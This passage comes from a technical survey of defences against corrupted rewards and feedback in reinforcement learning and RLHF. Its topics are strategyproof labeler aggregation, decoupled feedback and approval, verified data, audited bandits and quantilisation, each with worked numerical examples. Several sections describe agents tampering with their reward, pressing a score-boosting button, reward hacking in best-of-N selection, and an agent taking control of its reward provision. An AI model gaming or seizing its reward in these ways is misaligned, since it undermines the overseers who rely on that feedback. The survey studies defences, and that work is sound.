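A labeler may also lie without wishing to do harm, only to pull the policy toward their own taste. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (NeurIPS 2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues study k labelers with different reward functions. The goal is to find the policy with the highest social welfare, which is the average of the labelers' rewards. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can expect to gain by labeling according to a false reward function, whatever the others do.

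Many methods fail this test. Suppose labeler 1 values only detail and labeler 2 values only clarity. Answer a scores 0.5 on both, while answer b scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on clarity. If both are honest, the total reward is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a method that maximises the total picks a. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike clarity as much as they like detail, the two labelers' views on clarity cancel out. The method then picks b, which raises labeler 1's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers labeler 2's from 0.5 to 0.

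A single malicious labeler can ruin the outcome for everyone else. Suppose ten people each get a reward of 0.1 from answer a and nothing from b, while an eleventh gets 0.01 from b and nothing from a. Answer b also scores high on a feature that nobody cares about, such as length. If the eleventh labeler claims to value length strongly, b's apparent total can rise just above 1, and the method picks b. Total reward then falls from 1 to 0.01, and replacing 0.01 with a smaller number can make the ratio between the two totals arbitrarily large. The example depends on the ten having weak preferences and on the method accepting one labeler's claim to a preference as strong as all of theirs combined.

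### The price of removing the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. They prove this by treating preference learning as an election.

1. Treat each answer as a candidate with a feature of its own, so that labelers can have any ranking. Each labeler values their first choice at 1, their second at almost 1, and all others at almost 0.
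2. A strategyproof learning method then gives a voting rule under which no voter gains by lying.
3. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic rule of this kind with at least three possible winners always elects one fixed voter's favorite.
4. Suppose that voter's second choice is everyone else's first. The rule elects an answer with a total value of about 1, when another has a total of almost k.
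5. If the rule can elect only two candidates, choose a case in which everyone values both at almost nothing.

Randomizing does not help. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that a randomized strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules that follow one voter and rules restricted to two candidates. Suppose 11 labelers each value a different favorite at 1, a shared second choice at almost 1, and everything else at about 0. Following any one labeler gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice gives almost 11. With enough candidates, the rules restricted to two candidates almost never pick that second choice.

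To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that policies can adjust each feature's average independently of the others, anywhere within its range. The example with detail and clarity violates this assumption, because policies can add detail only by reducing clarity. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps.

1. Estimate each labeler's reward coefficients separately by maximum likelihood, with a confidence set around each estimate.
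2. For each feature, take the median coefficient across labelers, and consider every set of medians that the confidence sets allow.
3. Choose the policy with the highest welfare under the least favorable of these medians.

With independent features and exact estimates, only the sign of each feature's median coefficient affects the policy. Suppose five labelers' coefficients for formality are −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The median is 0.1, so the policy is as formal as possible. If the second labeler reports −10 instead of −0.2, the average becomes negative but the median is still 0.1, so the policy doesn't change. The labelers with positive coefficients have no reason to lie either, because the policy is already as formal as possible.

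With n comparisons per labeler, estimation errors can change a sign, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. The possible gain from lying is of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that measures how well the labeler's data cover all policies. The shortfall in welfare is of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term also has a coverage factor, but only for the best policy. For d = 10, 100 labelers and a million comparisons each, this comes to about 0.32 + 0.32. Reducing both terms to 0.1 would take 1,000 labelers with a billion comparisons each.

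The first term also depends on the median being close to the average. The proof assumes this for any well-behaved distribution of tastes, but it can fail when the distribution is skewed. If 60% of labelers have a coefficient of −0.1 and 40% have a coefficient of 1, the average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1. The method then chooses the wrong direction, however many labelers there are.

A saboteur who wants a bad policy loses nothing by lying, so removing the incentive to lie offers no protection. Taking the median of each reported coefficient still limits the damage, as it does with false rewards. If three of 11 labelers report arbitrary coefficients, each median has the right sign whenever the eight honest labelers agree on that sign. If the honest labelers disagree, three false reports may be enough to reverse the sign, and a malicious majority can always reverse it.

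## What trusted data, independent observation and randomised choice restore

Almost all the guarantees so far depend on a limit to how much feedback the adversary alters. When that limit is large or absent, a learner needs some other protection. It can observe the same reward from several places, check some of its data against a trusted source, or choose partly at random so that no single false reward decides the outcome.

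### Observing a reward from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot can observe the reward for being in the shower only while it is there. If its sensor gives a false reading in the shower, no observation from elsewhere can contradict it. Everitt and colleagues therefore study decoupled feedback, which lets the learner observe the rewards of states it is not in. At each step, the learner receives a report on a randomly drawn state. The report is blank if that state's reward is not visible from the learner's current state.

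Corruption here depends on the learner's location, not on the state that the report describes. In a corrupt state any report may be false, while in all other states every report is true or blank. If at most q states are corrupt, and the learner can get from any state to any other, it can find out every clean reward as long as each state's reward is visible from

- at least one state that the designers have made safe, or
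- more than 2q states.

A report from a safe state is always true. At most q reports are false, so if there are more than 2q reports, the true ones form a majority, and they all agree.

For two corrupt states, each reward must therefore be visible from at least five states. In the house with ten risky rooms, two are corrupt. If every room's reward is visible from every room, a robot that moves to a random room at each step needs about 520 steps on average to collect all 100 possible reports. The general formula in the proof gives a much looser figure of 400,000 steps.

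Once the robot knows the clean rewards, a standard algorithm gives it sublinear regret. The Bayesian agent that could lose 0.9 per step in this house also achieves sublinear regret. It minimises expected regret over all possible worlds, so on average it does at least as well as a learner that first collects the reports and then uses them. Since its prior gives every world some weight, it cannot keep losing at a constant rate in any of them.

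An example with two states shows what the extra reports add. Each reward is 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt.

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | Possible clean rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0 for state 1, 1 for state 2 | 0 for state 1, 1 for state 2 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | 0 for state 1 | 1 for state 2 | (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would mean that both states had produced false reports. Two reports are enough here only because they agree. If they disagreed, the learner could not tell which state was corrupt, so the theorem requires three when q = 1.

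Everitt and colleagues expect two kinds of feedback to meet the condition in practice. A supervisor can evaluate situations while the robot is back in the lab, a safe state, and stories can describe almost any situation and are available in many places. But the theorem addresses faulty sensors and doesn't cover mistakes shared by everyone who gives feedback. If everyone in the house wrongly believes that the robot should stand in the shower, the robot receives the same false report in every room.

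### Inferring rewards from what people do

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows, and the robot infers it from the person's actions. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), CIRL is meant to remove the robot's incentive to game human oversight.

Everitt and colleagues describe an informal dispute among researchers over whether cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) agents are immune to reward corruption. Some argue that these agents are immune because they use what they observe only as evidence about the reward, and so gain nothing by corrupting it. Others reply that a CIRL agent never observes the reward function, only actions that depend on it, and that a misread action can mislead the agent just as a false reward can. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes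 a similar approach to numerical rewards, which its agent treats as evidence about an unknown true utility function.

Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim of immunity. A robot can move to either of two states or let a person's action decide. When it lets the person decide in state 2, it always sees the person choose to stay, yet half the time they end up in state 1. Two explanations fit these observations equally well.

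| | The person prefers | Real action in state 2 | Why they reach state 1 half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 2 is corrupt | State 1 | Leave | Leaving works half the time |
| No state is corrupt | State 2 | Stay | Staying fails half the time |

The person's actions in state 1 have no effect on where they go, so they reveal nothing about which state is better. All the evidence comes from the state that may be corrupt. If the robot thinks corruption is less likely than not, it settles permanently in state 2. If the person in fact prefers state 1, the robot's regret is as high as possible.

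The robot in this example has no incentive to deceive itself, so the argument about incentives can be correct without protecting it. Everitt and colleagues add that this example is more contrived than the shower example, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

Later work returned to the agent's incentives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe design principles under which an agent does not gain from tampering with its reward function or the function's inputs. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* is more pessimistic. It considers an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations, such as a large reward that people send when they are satisfied with the world. The agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. No observation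 can refute this, so the agent has a reason to take control of the reward.

### Asking about one action while taking another

A learner can also separate the action it asks about from the action it takes. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use a supervisor who scores how good an action would be, including its long-term effects. At each step the learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and updates its policy using the supervisor's score for the other.

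Suppose a learner can work, which earns a score of 1, or press a button, which earns 0 but adds 10 to the next score. It currently chooses each action half the time.

| | Average score for working | Average score for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With decoupled approval, the button raises both averages equally, because whether the learner presses it does not depend on which action it asks about. The difference between the averages is 1, the same as without the button. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average policy update is then exactly what it would be without corruption, however much the button adds. Individual scores become noisier, since the score for working is sometimes 1 and sometimes 11.

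The proof covers only corruption that adds the same amount to the score for every action. If pressing the button raised only the scores for pressing, the averages would be 1 and 5, and the learner would learn to press it. In a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering, learners with decoupled approval did the task well without tampering with their feedback, while ordinary learners tampered with theirs. In these tests, the supervisor was a program that scored actions accurately, which people may not always do.

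### A short list of answers

When most of the data are corrupted, a majority vote among observations no longer helps. Let α = 1 − ε be the share of uncorrupted data. If α is one half, the adversary can supply a shifted copy of the uncorrupted data, and no learner can tell which half is real, though it can narrow the answer down to two candidates.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study two ways to make this precise. In list-decodable learning, which comes from earlier work, the algorithm returns at most m answers and succeeds if at least one is within a given error of the truth. In semi-verified learning, which they introduce, the algorithm returns one answer but also receives k verified examples, drawn from the same distribution as the honest data.

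An algorithm that returns a list of candidate answers can be turned into one that uses verified examples to find a single answer, and vice versa. About log m verified examples are enough to pick a good answer from m candidates. For the reverse, an algorithm that needs k verified examples can be run on many random groups of k untrusted examples, with each run adding an answer to the list. If 10% of the data is uncorrupted and k = 3, about one group in 1,000 is entirely uncorrupted, so a few thousand runs will probably put a good answer on the list.

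Estimating an average shows how strong these guarantees can be. Suppose each record has d measurements, and honest records have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. With at least d/α records, the algorithm of Charikar and colleagues returns on the order of 1/α candidates, the best of which has an error of at most order

σ · √(log(2/α)/α).

For α = 0.1, that means about ten candidates and an error of about 5.5σ, which does not grow with d. By comparison, a typical honest record with 10,000 measurements can be 100σ from the average.

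False records either resemble the honest ones and barely shift the result, or pull the result far away and look different enough for the algorithm to remove them as outliers or put them in a separate cluster. For some prediction problems, this narrows the possible answers so much that a single verified example is enough to choose a good one with high probability.

An error of several standard deviations is still too large for many purposes. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, any list whose length is polynomial in 1/α must allow an error of order √(log(1/α)). In November 2025, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can do better. To get the error down to τ, it is necessary and sufficient for the list to have a length L of order

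exp(log²(1/α)/τ²), up to a constant factor in the exponent.

L does not depend on the number of measurements. Picking the right candidate then requires on the order of (log L)/τ² verified examples. The table is calculated for d = 10,000, with a quarter of the untrusted data honest. All constants are set to 1, so the list lengths show only how fast L grows.

| Error τ | Length of list | Verified examples with untrusted data | Verified examples alone |
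|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 31 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | over 10⁸³ | 19,000 | 1,000,000 |

The method needs much less verified data but an enormous amount of untrusted data. Chen and colleagues' algorithm runs in time polynomial in d for fixed α and τ, but its guarantee requires at least about e^L untrusted records. No dataset could be that large at L = 2,200, so the result shows only what is possible in principle.

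### Crowds with a hostile majority

Steinhardt and colleagues' method for crowds in which most raters lie uses the same idea, with the manager's own ratings as the verified examples. It does not need questions with known answers, which open-ended tasks such as writing an encyclopedia article lack.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, determine how small the honest share can be when each reviewer judges r random items as good or bad. Honest reviewers are wrong on each item with probability p. A learner that knows the true answers for a fixed number of random items can recover nearly all the rest if

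α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

If r = 10 and honest reviewers never err, the honest share need only exceed 1/1,024. If they are wrong 20% of the time, it must exceed about 1/110.

The threshold comes from a counting argument. There are 2^r possible sets of answers to r items, and a random reviewer gives the correct set with probability at least α(1 − p)^r. Above the threshold, this probability is more than 1/2^r, so the learner can rule out every set that at most a fraction 1/2^r of the reviewers gave. At least one such set exists for any r items. Doing this for all groups of r items leaves only a limited number of substantially different solutions, and the learner uses the verified items to choose among them. At the threshold, hostile reviewers can make all 2^r sets equally common, so that the reviews contain no information.

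This approach requires about n^r reviewers for n items. For 1,000 items and r = 10, that is 10³⁰ reviewers. With r = 2 it is a million, but then more than a quarter of them must be honest. The method of Steinhardt and colleagues needs only about as many reviewers as items, but each reviewer must rate far more items.

Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, reduce the number of labels needed by asking several workers about the same item and removing those whose answers a trusted expert shows to be wrong. Suppose 20% of the workers are honest and wrong at most 1% of the time. In a large crowd, a wrong answer can then get at most 80.2% of the votes, with 80% from the dishonest workers and 0.2% from honest workers who make a mistake. If more than 80.2% of the workers agree, their answer must be right. Otherwise, the learner asks the expert and removes everyone who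 was wrong, which is at least 19.8% of the workers.

Dishonest workers must therefore either answer truthfully or be removed from the crowd. The number of questions the expert must answer depends on the share of honest workers but not on the size of the dataset. The method also works when workers compare two items, such as which of two patients is more likely to need intensive care. But honest workers must be wrong less than α/16 of the time, or 1.25% in this example. Many preference labels are much noisier, such as those from labelers who are wrong 20% of the time.

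### Paying to check rewards

A bandit learner can decide which rewards are worth checking. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the learner can obtain the clean reward of the action it has just played, for example through an audit or a secure connection. A strong adversary may alter every unchecked reward.

Their simplest algorithm checks every reward until it has found the best action with a failure probability of at most 1/T. From then on it plays that action and ignores all rewards, so later corruption has no effect. The expected number of checks and the regret are at most of order

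Σ (log T)/Δ(a)² and Σ (log T)/Δ(a).

With two actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, this comes to about 1,400 checks and a regret of about 140, the same order as on clean data. Rangi and colleagues also prove that the number of checks must grow about as fast as log T to keep regret of order log T.

These figures assume that the learner can keep checking until it is sure. If it can make at most B checks and the adversary can corrupt rewards without limit, the regret on some problem is at least of order T√(K/B). For two actions and 1,400 checks, this is about 38,000. The gap in that problem is only about 0.04, which is too small for 1,400 checks to reveal reliably, and the unchecked rewards don't help. To guarantee the usual regret of order √(KT) for every gap, the learner would have to check a constant share of the rounds.

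A limited number of checks is more useful against a weak adversary with budget C. Rangi and colleagues modify the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues so that it checks the first B/K plays of each action and then keeps its estimates close to the checked averages. The corruption term becomes

K · min(C, T/√(B/K)),

apart from logarithms. With two actions, 20,000 checks and C = 100,000, it falls from 200,000 to 20,000. The checks improve this bound only if C exceeds 10,000. A similar result against a strong adversary requires the learner to know C, and Rangi and colleagues left the case of an unknown C open.

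Language model developers can use a few trusted scores in a similar way. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several imperfect models when generating answers and sets their weights using a few answers scored with the true reward.

### Choosing at random among good states

Without a trusted source, a learner can still avoid relying solely on the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Their learner visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

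The guarantee holds in the same kind of easy environment where the Bayesian agent could fail. In such an environment, at most q of the S states are corrupt, and at most a fraction δ of the states have a clean reward below δ. The bound follows in four steps.

1. At least (1 − δ)S states have a clean reward of δ or more. The worst the adversary can do is add q states that look equally good but have a clean reward of 0. (Hiding good states would use up corrupt states and do less harm.)
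2. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most q/((1 − δ)S). Otherwise the learner gets at least δ per step, so its average clean reward is at least δ · [1 − q/((1 − δ)S)].
3. This is largest when 1 − δ = √(q/S), where it equals (1 − √(q/S))².
4. No policy can collect more than 1 per step, so

average regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, √(q/S) is about 0.032 and the bound is 0.06. The learner gives up about 0.03 by accepting any reward above 0.968, and loses another 0.03 because about one run in 32 ends in a corrupt state. Those runs are much worse than the average loss suggests, because the learner stays in the corrupt state and collects no true reward.

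| Share of corrupt states | Threshold δ | Bound on regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The last row applies to the house with ten rooms. If the clean rewards of rooms 1 and 10 are swapped, the learner chooses among rooms 6 to 10, which have an average clean reward of 0.62. It loses 0.38 per step on average, whereas an agent that settles in room 10 loses 0.9.

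### Why softmax is not enough

Many algorithms already randomise, such as softmax, which picks each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward of 0.99, and 99 others lead to the same corrupt state, with an observed reward of 1 and a clean reward of 0. Softmax gives each of the 99 at least as much probability as the good action, so it nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser chooses between the two states, not among the 100 actions, so it picks the uncorrupted state half the time.

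Choosing at random among high-scoring policies has the same weakness, since many policies can collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore give a general version that chooses among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. Its bound is weak when the learner has to travel between rewards. If a policy cycles through four states and earns a reward of 1 in two of them, δ can be at most ½, so the bound is at least 0.5 even without corruption. Finding suitable policies also takes too much data and computation to be practical.

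The main result depends on high rewards being common. Everitt and colleagues used a grid of 25 tiles to test what happens when they are not. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 but a clean reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a clean reward of 0.9, and the rest had 0.1. These are the average clean rewards over 100 runs of a million steps.

| Learner | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
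|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantiliser did better with more goal tiles, while Q-learning stayed on the corrupt tile in every case. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.45 for the quantilisers in the table.

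*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies how to choose one of N language model answers using scores from a reward model. It proves that if the scoring errors follow a normal distribution, always choosing the top-scoring answer leads to greater overrating as N grows, while randomised selection keeps the average overrating bounded. The theorem does not cover errors chosen by an adversary.

In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested random choice among high-scoring candidates, with 75 candidates per decision. Random choice helped only modestly, and no single level of randomness was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimisation in this way is not worth the lost performance, because it makes an agent worse at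 everything, including harmless tasks.

### Costs and weak points

| Protection | Cost in an example | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation from other states | Five views of each state if two are corrupt | An error that looks the same from everywhere |
| Decoupled approval | Noisier scores, and a supervisor who can judge long-term effects | Tampering that favors particular actions |
| Verified examples | About 31 for an error of 0.5 with a quarter of the data honest, plus a vast untrusted dataset | Too small an honest share, or false "verified" examples |
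| Paid checks | About 1,400 in a million rounds at a gap of 0.1 | Gaps too small for the number of checks |
| Quantilisation | Up to 0.06 per step with 0.1% of states corrupt | Few good states, or many corrupt ones |

Quantilisation is the only one of these methods that uses just the observed rewards, and the only one whose loss per step does not shrink with more time or data. In the house with ten rooms, its bound on average regret stays at 0.69 however long the agent runs. If a supervisor in an additional, safe room could judge the other ten, average regret would fall to zero. Everitt and colleagues left open whether combining quantilisation with observations from other places gives a better bound when some rewards are visible from too few places for a majority vote.
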